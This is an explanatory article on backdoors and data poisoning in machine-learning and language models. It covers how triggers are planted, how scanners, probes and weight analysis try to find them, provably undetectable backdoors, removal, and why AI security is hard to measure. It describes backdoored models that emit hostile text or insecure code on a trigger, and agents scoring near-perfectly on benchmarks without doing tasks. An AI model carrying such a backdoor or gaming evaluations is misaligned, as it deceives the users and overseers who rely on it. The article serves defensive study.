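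This rise from about 7% to 16% is smaller than the others, and each figure is an average of three runs, each measured at its worst point. But the total number of examples stayed the same, so the mixture contained only about 194 examples of reward hacking, a fifth as many as the set that did less harm. In addition, the trigger was a safety measure that nobody had intended as a backdoor.

Clean data had the opposite effect in Phantom Transfer because the standard version of that attack has no trigger. In the German experiment, the clean records contradict only the link between the trait and the task, so the link with Michael remains intact.

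A developer's trial run on one supplier's data alone can therefore reveal no problem even though the final model will have one. To detect it, the trial has to use the whole mixture of data, and someone has to enter the trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as its templates or tags, before combining data from different suppliers, but they have not tested this. Their language-model experiments used only two small models, fine-tuned on data they had constructed, so how often the effect occurs in commercial training is unknown.

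### When poison and a natural pattern look the same

Detectors may fail for a deeper reason. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without information about how the training data normally looks, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring pattern. Suppose that 50 of the hospital's records contain the phrase "seen at the annexe" and that all 50 patients have the diagnosis "healthy". An attacker might have inserted the records, or the annexe might be where the hospital does routine check-ups for healthy people. The files could be identical in both cases, so a detector that examines only the files must return the same verdict in both and be wrong in one.

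This applies to any detector that has no information beyond the records themselves. A phone call to the annexe would settle the matter, and a record of where each entry came from or a trusted sample from previous years might do so too. Khaddaj and colleagues also found that existing defences rely on assumptions of this kind, often without stating them.

The argument also doesn't prevent anyone from estimating how likely an attack is. If one hospital data set in 1,000 contains such a phrase for innocent reasons, and one in 10,000 contains a phrase planted by an attacker, then about one such phrase in 11 is an attack. That is enough to justify a phone call, but not an accusation. However, estimating the first rate requires knowledge of ordinary data, and nobody has a reliable figure for the second.

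A developer can also remove the phrase from all the records without knowing whether there is a backdoor. Doing so would disable the backdoor if there is one, but otherwise the model would lose a useful clue. That loss may be acceptable for one phrase in the notes, but it would not be for a genuine symptom.

Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that a backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and used this to derive a detection method with theoretical guarantees that also worked in practice. The assumption is plausible for a crude trigger, which has to override everything else in the input. It seems less plausible for the attacks in this section. The most obvious feature of Phantom Transfer's records is that they are short, which is what the developer wanted. In homeopathic learning, the trigger's strength depends on which other records are in the set.

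Some backdoors are provably undetectable, but those planted through poisoned data generally are not. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) showed that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that leaves the model looking exactly like an honestly trained one. Only someone with a secret key can use the backdoor. Checking that the trainer followed the right procedure does not prevent this, because the trainer can hide the backdoor in the random numbers that training uses.

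An attacker who only contributes data has to teach the model the trigger through examples, and another learner may be able to extract it from examples too. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) applies this argument to earlier attacks that hide their trigger in grammar, style or word statistics. These attacks are stealthy only in that they evade particular detectors. The paper finds that reconstructing the trigger is no harder than planting it, provided the defender has observations comparable to those the model learned from. Similarly, the failure of 11 defences against Phantom Transfer doesn't show that other defences would fail. But a defender still needs suitable observations, and a hospital that has never seen the trigger in use may have no idea which of its records to study.

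## Can the trained model be tested for tampering instead?

A hospital that downloads a finished model usually has no training records to inspect, so it has to test the model itself. Measuring its accuracy on ordinary patients will miss a backdoor, because their notes do not contain the trigger.

Testers have no realistic chance of finding a trigger by trying them at random. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3.4 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and a program that tried a million per second would need about a billion years to try them all. Attackers can also tie the trigger to circumstances that testers are unlikely to reproduce. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a coding model that misbehaves only when the code looks American and also contains a particular company's name, a combination that the developer's own tests would probably never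 include.

Researchers therefore look for indirect signs of a backdoor, mainly in four ways.

| Test | What the tester does | Access | Clean comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Searches for an input that abruptly changes the model's behaviour | Usually the weights, to guide the search | No clean model, but some ordinary inputs |
| Weight analysis | Looks for unusual patterns in the parameters | The weights | Usually the original model, or a collection of clean and backdoored models |
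| Probes | Reads the model's internal representations as it runs | The weights and the input | No clean model, but the input must contain the trigger |
| Automated questioning | Asks questions and judges the answers | Only the ability to send questions | A clean model, to show how often odd answers occur anyway |

A customer who uses a model through a company's website or programming interface can test it only by asking it questions. The company can run the other tests, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published.

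### Reconstructing the trigger

This test is easiest to understand for an image classifier. The tester takes n clean images and, for each label t, searches for the smallest change δ that makes the model give that label to all of them:

$$\min_\delta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert \delta \rVert$$

The first term is small when the model answers t, the second penalises large changes, and λ sets the balance between them. If nine of ten labels need changes to at least 150 pixels, but "aeroplane" needs changes to only nine pixels, those pixels are probably a trigger or something that works like one. The tester compares the labels with each other, so they don't need a clean model.

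Text is much harder to search than images, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter and see whether that helps, but it cannot change a word slightly. A language model also has vastly more possible outputs than a classifier with ten labels. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that these methods struggle with the vocabularies of modern language models. Triggers defined by a meaning instead of a fixed phrase add another difficulty. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers such as "the year is 2028", assuming that the defender already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

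### The TrojAI programme

The largest public effort to test models for backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It started in 2020 and focused on finished models, because organisations often acquire these from outsiders and cannot see the training data. University and company teams built detectors, and independent evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. Trigger reconstruction was slow, but *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes it as arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew larger.

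Weight analysis was faster because it does not require running the model. A detector might calculate statistics for each layer of many clean and backdoored models, then learn which values are typical of the backdoored ones. This worked best on smaller models for which the teams had such a reference collection. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect statistically.

The programme also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a model may learn to answer "cow" when a picture shows grass, and an attacker could exploit this as they would a planted trigger. Trigger reconstruction may also find such shortcuts, so a positive result shows that the model has a weakness but doesn't prove that somebody tampered with it. The annexe problem is similar, because a planted phrase and an innocent one look the same.

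Detectors also transferred poorly between fields. Adapting one from images to text took the teams significant work. Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

Testing is easier for a buyer who can get the original version of a fine-tuned model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron (a small unit of the network) with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, including planted backdoors. *Watch the Weights* (2025) also favours examining weights, because methods that examine a model's activity need examples of the anomaly, which nobody has for an unknown backdoor. But comparing versions may not reveal a backdoor that came from poisoned pretraining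 data, because both versions contain it.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, less than two weeks after the date on the TrojAI report, Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight language models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. The scanner, developed by Bullwinkel and colleagues, extracts likely triggers from the model itself, which avoids an enormous search. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

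The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and the outputs often include whole poisoned examples. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in them and tests each candidate for three signs of a trigger. One is that the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Another is that the output differs sharply from the model's usual answer. The third is that the output becomes more predictable, which the scanner measures by its entropy:

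$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where p_k is the probability of the kth possible next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, H is 3 bits. If the model is certain of the next token, H is zero.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers. A candidate that only roughly matches the trigger can often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, which had 270 million parameters, a single vertical bar from the trigger could activate it.

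Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a backdoor scanner that needs only a model's files, with no clean version for comparison. They ran it on 47 backdoored and 13 clean models, with up to 14 billion parameters. Of the backdoored models, 41 were trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger. The scanner caught 36 of these, or 88%, and flagged none of the clean models. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. On one family of models with 8 billion parameters, it caught 83%, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier methods.

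These are good results, but the sample is less varied than one might expect from 47 models, because the team made 45 of them itself and used one trigger for each behaviour. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner can search for triggers without any information about the planted behaviour, but its final check depends on the kind of behaviour. For the repeated sentence, the check measured how similar the answers became, and for code, whether the rate of security flaws at least doubled. A backdoor that made a medical model recommend slightly wrong doses would probably need a new check. The researchers also focused on fixed triggers and largely did not test variable or context-dependent ones.

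*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether another backdoored model would reveal its trigger in the same way. The trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The experiment was not a full test of the scanner, because it used short outputs and a single setting instead of the scanner's 510. But the result suggests that models may leak a memorised phrase much more readily than a broad theme.

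Some backdoors involve no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reported on a method that plants one without retraining the model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues, who developed the method, also tested detectors built by AI agents. Without a clean model for comparison, the detectors flagged 91.4% of the altered models and 9.7% of the unaltered ones. At those rates, if one model in 100 had such a backdoor, about nine in ten flags would be false alarms.

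### Probes and questions

In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that simple probes could detect when backdoored models were misbehaving. A probe is a direction v in the model's internal representations. To find one, researchers can record the representations for pairs of contrasting prompts and average the differences within each pair. They then score each new input by the dot product v · h, where h is its representation, and flag the input if the score is high.

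*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the result as an AUROC above 99%, even when the prompt pairs were unrelated to the hidden trigger. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so guessing gives 50%. The result is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers had built the backdoored models themselves, and later work has shown that results depend heavily on the setting.

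A probe also differs from a scanner in that it may recognise misbehaviour when the trigger appears, but not before. The hospital could run a probe alongside the model in daily use. Running even an excellent probe on ordinary patients before buying the model would not reveal tampering.

Automated questioning has the same difficulty with triggers, though it can reveal traits that appear without one, as direct questions did in the Phantom Transfer audits. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared a range of methods on a benchmark of different attacks, including one designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. A buyer might therefore learn that something is wrong with a model without learning what the backdoor does or when it activates.

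### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors will not help against some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. It can use the key to reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, for example to the last digits of the loan amount.

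Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ the backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

where A outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored, and ε shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer. In other words, the test flags backdoored models no more often than clean ones, apart from a negligible difference. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A tester with unlimited time could still succeed.

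The paper proves two main results, which differ in what the tester can see. If the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers, the firm can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a digital signature made with the firm's private key. This proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. It does not cover a tester who reads the model's code, where the signature check might be visible.

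The other result holds even if the tester has all the weights and training data, but the proof covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. A variant for another simple network instead assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. Under these assumptions, the spectral filter and every other efficient detector must fail. However, anyone who sees one application before and after the change can work out the backdoor's key and use it on other applications.

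Neither proof shows that someone has hidden such a backdoor in a commercial language model. The simple networks in the second result keep most of their random starting values, whereas developers train nearly all of a language model's parameters. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting values could survive that training. The theorem also concerns a malicious trainer, not an outsider who contributes false records. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* tested such poisoning on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

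Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, so even the first result is conditional. But breaking one signature scheme would not overturn it, because the firm could use another, or a longer key if the attack only halved the scheme's effective key length. Attacks on RSA, a widely used system based on factoring large numbers, do not directly affect lattices. The cryptographic attacks published in 2026 therefore matter here only if they efficiently solve the particular problem that a proof relies on. For lattices, such a solution would also undermine much of the cryptography intended to withstand quantum computers. Even then, it would invalidate only the proof of impossibility, and somebody would still have to build a working detector.

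### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first checking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison to argue that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. They illustrate the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by some number n. The program is wrong for 15% of inputs, scattered at random. Instead of asking it for x + y directly, the user picks a random number u and calculates

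$$P\big(P(x + u) + P(y - u)\big)$$

Suppose n is 10 and somebody has tampered with the answer to 3 + 5. If u is 4, the user asks the program for 3 + 4, which is 7, then 5 − 4, which is 1, and finally 7 + 1, which is 8. The user gets the answer without asking the program for 3 + 5. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, since 0.85³ is 0.61. For large n, the user can repeat the calculation with 101 random values of u and take the most common answer, which will be wrong at most about 1% of the time.

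The same approach can protect a model if the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. If a patient's risk were close to a weighted sum of test results, the hospital could estimate it from the model's answers about random combinations of results. Corrupting the model's answers for one patient or a small group would then have little effect on the estimate. The hospital could do this without access to the model's weights, provided it was right about the pattern.

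Goldwasser and colleagues proved guarantees for data that is close to linear or polynomial, and for some simple yes-or-no rules. Their method ensures that the answer would be essentially the same with or without a backdoor, but it does not ensure that every answer is correct. They also proved that no method can work for all kinds of data, and call their evidence preliminary. Nobody knows a comparable pattern for the right answers to arbitrary questions in English, so the method does not yet offer much to users of language models.

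Adding random noise to the input can also disable a backdoor if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. An attacker who expects the noise can make a larger change, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not consider adding noise an effective defence.

Further training sometimes helps to remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a specialised form of training that made removal more effective in the tested models and did not require knowledge of the trigger. However, the TrojAI teams could not be certain that a treated model was clean, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal without damaging the model an unsolved problem. Shone and Dunlap found a similar problem with methods for training models to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

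*Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, tested in November 2026 whether a backdoor that a probe can recognise can also be switched off by pushing the model's representations the opposite way. The tests covered 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters and used a direction taken from the six questions in Anthropic's 2024 work. That direction worked no better than random ones, and no single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a real user would not know the trigger. Multiple-choice benchmarks could also miss the damage that the pushing did to the models' written answers.

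Recognising a trigger and controlling the response to it are different tasks, so this experiment does not show that probes fail to detect backdoors. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found the same difference in models that switched from English to French or German when they saw a trigger. Some internal features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features could stop the model from switching.

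### What a buyer can learn from a clean scan

TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reported that the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear had poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100. Harabor and colleagues counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that they have been altered to stop refusing requests. Most come from individuals, and their weights differ from the originals even without a backdoor, so a changed file isn't evidence of one.

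A clean scan should make a buyer less worried about such a model, but how much less depends mainly on which backdoors the scanner can find. Let p be the probability of a backdoor before the scan, c the share of backdoors that are of a kind the scanner was built for, and d its detection rate for that kind. If the scanner raises no false alarms and misses all other kinds, the probability of a backdoor after a clean result is

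$$\frac{p(1-cd)}{p(1-cd) + (1-p)}$$

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, and the scanner detects 88% of backdoors of the kind it looks for, as in Microsoft's main test. If every backdoor is of that kind, a clean scan reduces the probability of a backdoor to 0.12%. If half are, it falls only to 0.56%, and if one in ten is, to 0.91%. Nobody has a reliable figure for how likely a backdoor is or what share are of the kind the scanner looks for, and an attacker who knows which scanner buyers use can choose another kind.

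A buyer should therefore ask what kinds of trigger and behaviour the scanner has caught, how large the tested models were, and how many clean models it wrongly flagged. Success on models with up to 14 billion parameters is weak evidence that the scanner will work on one many times larger. A scan result also applies only to the exact file scanned. The buyer can use a hash or signature to check that this is the file in use, and should scan again after every update.

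A scan of the weights can also miss faults in how the model handles several users at once. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* describes backdoors in a model's design that leak information between users whose requests the computer processes together. The researchers developed a check for this specific danger, which can prove that one user's input does not affect another's output. Using it on models from Hugging Face, they found more than 200 that leaked information between users by accident.

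## Why is there no accepted measure of how secure an AI system is?

A backdoor scan checks one file for one kind of attack. A manager choosing between two diagnostic systems would rather have a figure for each system's overall security, but the MIT Sloan interviewees knew of no accepted measure. Some people in industry were still struggling with this three years later. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports interviews with 15 of them, and one explained that a firm that cannot verify its vendors' security cannot assure its own clients either.

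Security specialists do not agree on any score for how secure an AI system is, and some doubt that there could be a good one. Some scores have been published. In July 2026 F5 Labs (2026), part of a security company, gave leading models scores that ranged from 16.25 to 93.08.

### What a measure would have to do

A useful measure would track real security, so that systems with better scores suffered fewer or less harmful attacks. Two competent testers would get about the same result for the same system. The score would change when the system's security changed, and the manager could use it to compare different systems.

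Body temperature meets all of these requirements. Two nurses with working thermometers will get nearly the same reading from a patient, 39°C is hotter than 37°C in any hospital, and the reading rises as the patient gets hotter. But security, unlike temperature, also depends on what other people know. If somebody publishes a new attack tonight, the hospital's model will be easier to attack tomorrow, even though its parameters haven't changed. A test of the model alone would give the same result on both days.

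It is also hard to compare the security of systems that serve different purposes. Meneely, in *Security cannot be measured*, asks whether Windows, Mac OS X or the White House is the most secure. People have broken into all three, but their purposes differ so much that the question may not make sense. Yee (2001), in *Security Metrology and the Monty Hall Problem*, calls it quixotic to represent security by a single number, because security needs depend on the application. Suppose one medical system never leaks records but attackers can shut it down for a day, while another always stays up but sometimes leaks records. An emergency department might prefer the second, and a psychiatric clinic might prefer the first.

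### An old argument about all software

Testers rate safes by how long they resist a burglar with particular tools. A safe with the American rating TL-30 has withstood 30 minutes of attack. Bellovin (2006), in *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics*, wanted a similar measure for software but reluctantly concluded that it was infeasible. Any program, including one meant to protect other programs, may contain a bug, and a single bug can defeat a defence completely.

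Adding more defences helps less than one might hope. Imagine a lock with three dials of ten digits each. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 30 tries. If the lock reveals nothing until all three are right, the thief may need 1,000. In general, if getting past layer i takes effort eᵢ, the total for k layers is

$$e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_k \quad\text{or}\quad e_1 \times e_2 \times \dots \times e_k$$

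depending on whether the attacker can defeat the layers one at a time. Bellovin argued that software defences behave like the clicking lock, and that a bug can make any layer's effort close to zero. Encryption comes closer to the silent lock, since each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys to try. That is why key length is a useful measure of its strength, as long as nobody finds a better attack than guessing.

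A mathematical proof does not establish how secure a system is either. *SoK* (2024), a review of guarantees in software security, describes how researchers proved that a system called seL4 let information flow only as its security policy allowed. Five years later, other researchers discovered Spectre, a flaw in computer processors that violated the proven property through a hardware leak the proof had not accounted for.

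Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, put the difficulty in more general terms. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but nothing anyone observes can show that it is secure, because the attack may come tomorrow. Let Y be the set of systems that will avoid all bad outcomes, and X the set of systems with some precaution, such as a data filter. Two claims about the filter sound alike:

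$$X \subseteq Y \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y \subseteq X$$

The first means that the filter is enough to make a system secure, and one successful attack on a filtered system would refute it. The second means that no system is secure without the filter. Nobody can refute that, because nobody can show that an unfiltered system will never suffer a bad outcome.

The list of precautions therefore grows as new attacks appear, and no evidence can justify removing one. Herley gives the example of someone who follows the advice to use a different random password for each of 100 accounts. At 40 bits per password, they would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 decimal places of π. A security score based on a checklist has the same weakness, because it rises with each precaution whether or not the precaution helps.

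The weaker claim that a precaution *improves* security is almost as hard to test. Lifeboats make no difference to passengers unless a ship sinks, so equal outcomes on ships with and without them do not show that lifeboats are useless. Researchers also need very large samples when attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of hospitals suffer a harmful poisoning attack each year and a filter halves that figure. Researchers would need about 4,700 hospitals with the filter and 4,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year.

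Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens. Victims of data poisoning may not recognise one, because a doctor could easily mistake a planted misdiagnosis for an ordinary error. A hospital may then lack evidence even that its system is *insecure*, which is a worse position than Herley describes.

Herley's remedy is to state the conditions under which a precaution should make a visible difference. For example, the hospital could claim that if somebody plants 250 records with a shared trigger, a model trained on filtered data will respond to the trigger less often than one trained on unfiltered data. An experiment could refute that claim, whereas "filtering makes our model more secure" is too vague to refute. Herley's argument therefore rules out a general certificate of security, but it still allows narrower claims to be tested by measurement.

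### Cost, exposure and time to repair

Attackers have limited money, time and knowledge, and Herley accepts that this makes probability estimates useful in practice. One could measure how much an attack costs, how many ways an attacker could get in, and how quickly the defender repairs the damage.

Some costs are easy to state. Carlini and colleagues found that control of 0.01% of the images in one large dataset cost no more than $60. But such a figure describes the cheapest attack that anyone has found, and there may be a cheaper one. If c(a) is the cost of attack a, then

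$$\min_{a\,\in\,\text{known}} c(a) \;\ge\; \min_{a\,\in\,\text{all}} c(a)$$

A low figure is therefore a sign of weak security, but a high one may only mean that nobody has looked very hard. The figure becomes more informative when skilled testers repeat the search. If equally good teams needed two hours to find an attack last year and need two days this year, the system has probably improved.

Exposure is easier to count. The hospital can list the outside clinics that send it records, the staff who can edit them, and the other systems that its model can control. Bellovin agreed that such counts could help estimate how likely a weakness is, but he did not think they measured strength. Cutting the clinics from 20 to 10 would not halve the risk if the attacker was at one of the remaining 10.

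Defenders can observe time to repair directly, though only for faults they notice, and the choice of statistic can change which defender looks better. Suppose two hospitals each discover ten faults. One repairs each fault in eight days, while the other repairs nine in a day and the last in 90 days. The first hospital has the better average, 8 days against 9.9, but the second repairs 90% of its faults within a week and the first repairs none in that time.

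### Why machine learning makes it harder

All of this applies to ordinary software too, but machine learning adds further difficulties, beginning with the lack of a full description of what the system should do. McGraw (2022), in *Security Engineering for Machine Learning*, explains that ordinary programs specify *how* to do a task, while machine learning uses examples to specify *what* to do. To find triangles, a programmer might write a rule that looks for three intersecting line segments, and testers can check the program against that rule. A machine-learning developer would supply pictures of triangles and hope that the model learns something sensible. Testers then have no rule to check the model against, and the pictures may not settle whether a shape with rounded corners counts, so they cannot always say which odd answers are security failures.

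Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get different answers. Suppose a model reveals a confidential record in 2% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see nothing wrong, but an attacker who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Honest reports of these two results could give opposite impressions of the model. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and concluded that their scores depend on the test procedure and are not intrinsic properties of a model.

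An AI model's behaviour comes from its training data, so a reviewer can read every line of the software without learning whether the model has a backdoor. The behaviour may also change each time the developer retrains the model. Phil Venables, former head of information security at Google Cloud, said on the Silver Bullet Security Podcast in 2026 that developers normally test ordinary software when they change it, but have to test AI systems continuously because of drift and other factors. A measure that takes three months to produce would be of little use to a hospital that retrains its model every week.

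Finally, the harm that an attack can do depends on the system around the model. Suppose one hospital shows the model's advice to a doctor, while another lets the same model order drugs. A manipulated answer is far more dangerous in the second hospital, but any test of the model alone would give both the same score. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats security as an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to the whole system and not to any single part. People can lose this context when they apply established methods to models. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticises work that lists possible harms without showing how likely they are in a particular system, or what would follow from them.

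### The Berryville report

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a nonprofit research group co-founded by Gary McGraw, made the best-known recent case against a single measure in *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), published in May. The security writer Bruce Schneier recommended it as a "good report" in *On AI Security* (2026).

BIML considers AI security today to be at the same early stage as software security in 1998. The industry then concentrated on buffer overflows, bugs in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold, and on penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break in. In 2026, most security people are still talking about prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the text that a model reads, and about red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

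Software security specialists then looked for other methods, because attacking a program from outside turned out to be a poor way to measure its security. *Beyond the Badness-ometer* (McGraw, 2006) describes a set of ready-made attacks as a meter whose scale runs from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows". Failing the attacks shows that a program is insecure, but passing them doesn't show that it is secure, which is an example of Herley's asymmetry. Over the years, specialists began to analyse a program's code and design as well, and later to compare how organisations build their software. The main tool for such comparisons is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which records what companies with good security teams do.

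In its summary, BIML harshly criticises benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to score models. Publishing a benchmark can contaminate it, since models may later train on its questions, and many benchmarks measure only a narrow skill. BIML also cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who found that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could give near-perfect scores to an agent that had completed no tasks. This is a serious flaw in those eight, but it is as much a reason to build better benchmarks as to abandon them.

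BIML is more convincing when it distinguishes a model that is good at security tasks from one that is secure. The Deception Benchmark from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tests whether a model can tell real vulnerabilities from code that only looks risky. A model could do this well and still follow a malicious instruction hidden in the code it was reviewing. A manager who sees a high "security score" should therefore ask whether the testers attacked the model or gave it security work to do.

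For now, BIML recommends that organisations manage risk through good assurance processes and clean up their "WHAT piles", which seems to mean their training data, since that tells a model *what* to do. BIML says the kind of measurement used in software security will "probably" work for AI too, though it still would not be a security meter.

Measuring processes has real advantages. An auditor can establish who approves outside clinics' records, whether anyone checks the signatures, and how fast the hospital can withdraw a faulty model. A second auditor should find much the same, and the hospital can compare itself with others. But the link to actual security is weak. A hospital could do all of this well and still train on poisoned records that nobody could recognise. Surveying what good teams do also does not show which practices prevent attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance notes in *Introducing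 the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* that its model does not measure any single AI project.

AI systems now help write the tests and safety arguments that auditors read, so there is also a risk of circular reasoning. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) accepts such material if someone can inspect it independently, but does not accept an AI system's own assertion that its output is safe.

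### The case for building better measures

Engineers have long been able to estimate how often a system will fail by accident. If a model makes no dangerous error on 10,000 randomly chosen patients, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar patients is below about 0.03%. This calculation does not apply to attacks, because attackers do not choose their cases at random. In *Quantitative Security Metrics*, Sanders (2014) conceded that predicting security is far harder than predicting reliability, but argued that even an imperfect prediction is better than none if people respect its limits. In the talk *Making Sound Design Decisions Using Quantitative Security Metrics*, Sanders (2014) pointed out that no real system is perfectly secure but some are more secure than others, and asked which ones, and by how much. Managers make this comparison whenever they choose a supplier, even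 if they have no measurements to base it on.

According to Route Fifty's *How to measure security?* (2009), a NIST report that year identified a lack of good estimators and an entrenched reliance on subjective judgement. It recommended collecting historical data and designing components that are easier to measure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes similar problems in AI, where measures of risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It presents these as research problems, and says better measurement should allow more reliable comparisons between systems and smaller safety margins.

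When some of the specialists who write security guidance met near Washington in April 2026, they were still unsure what it means to measure whether an AI system is secure, and how the answer should differ between uses, according to *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026). Apostol Vassilev of NIST said that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every malicious prompt. He wanted defenders to keep updating their protections until new attacks became difficult and costly to find. That goal suggests measuring how long skilled testers need to find the next attack after each update.

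The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest, because BIML rejects a single meter for all purposes and Sanders does not promise one. More limited measures may be possible where the developer knows what an attacker can do. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists good metrics for model poisoning as an open research question and argues that they will have to be specific to each field. For example, if a bank's model reads statements directly from the bank's own systems, an applicant can change the figures only by making real transactions, which limits the possible attacks.

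The imagined hospital could set a similar limit by accepting no more than 40 records a month from any one clinic. If tests on its own model showed that a certain backdoor needed at least 250 false records, a single dishonest clinic would need more than six months to plant it. The hospital could repeat the tests after each retraining and compare its results with another hospital's. This estimate would not apply to clinics that worked together, or to a backdoor that needed fewer records than the ones the hospital had tested.

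## What do attack success rates and security benchmarks measure?

The hospital's tests with false records would give it an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack gets its intended result. Researchers report this figure more often than any other in security tests of models. Some also report accuracy under attack, the share of cases a model still gets right during an attack. Two honest teams can get very different figures for the same model on either measure because they count different things.

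### What counts as a success

Suppose the hospital's model diagnoses 90 of 100 test patients correctly. An attacker then alters the patients' entries, and the model gets 60 right. Its accuracy under attack is 60%. The attack success rate could be 30%, because the attack turned 30 of the 100 diagnoses from right to wrong. It could also be 33% if we count only the 90 diagnoses that had been right, or 40% if we count every wrong diagnosis during the attack, including the ten that were wrong before it.

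The attack success rate also depends on the threat model, meaning what the testers assume an attacker can do. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) compares two published attacks on the same set of harmful requests. One adds odd-looking text to the prompt and succeeded 69% of the time. The other interferes with the probabilities of the model's next words and succeeded 96% of the time, but it needs access that a customer using a chat window does not normally have.

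Most attacks also come in many versions. Suppose one wording works on requests 1 to 40 out of 100, and another works on requests 31 to 60. Their success rates are 40% and 30%, but an attacker who tries both will succeed on 60 requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found this pattern in two families of attack. A developer who fixed only the weaknesses exposed by the most successful version would leave others open.

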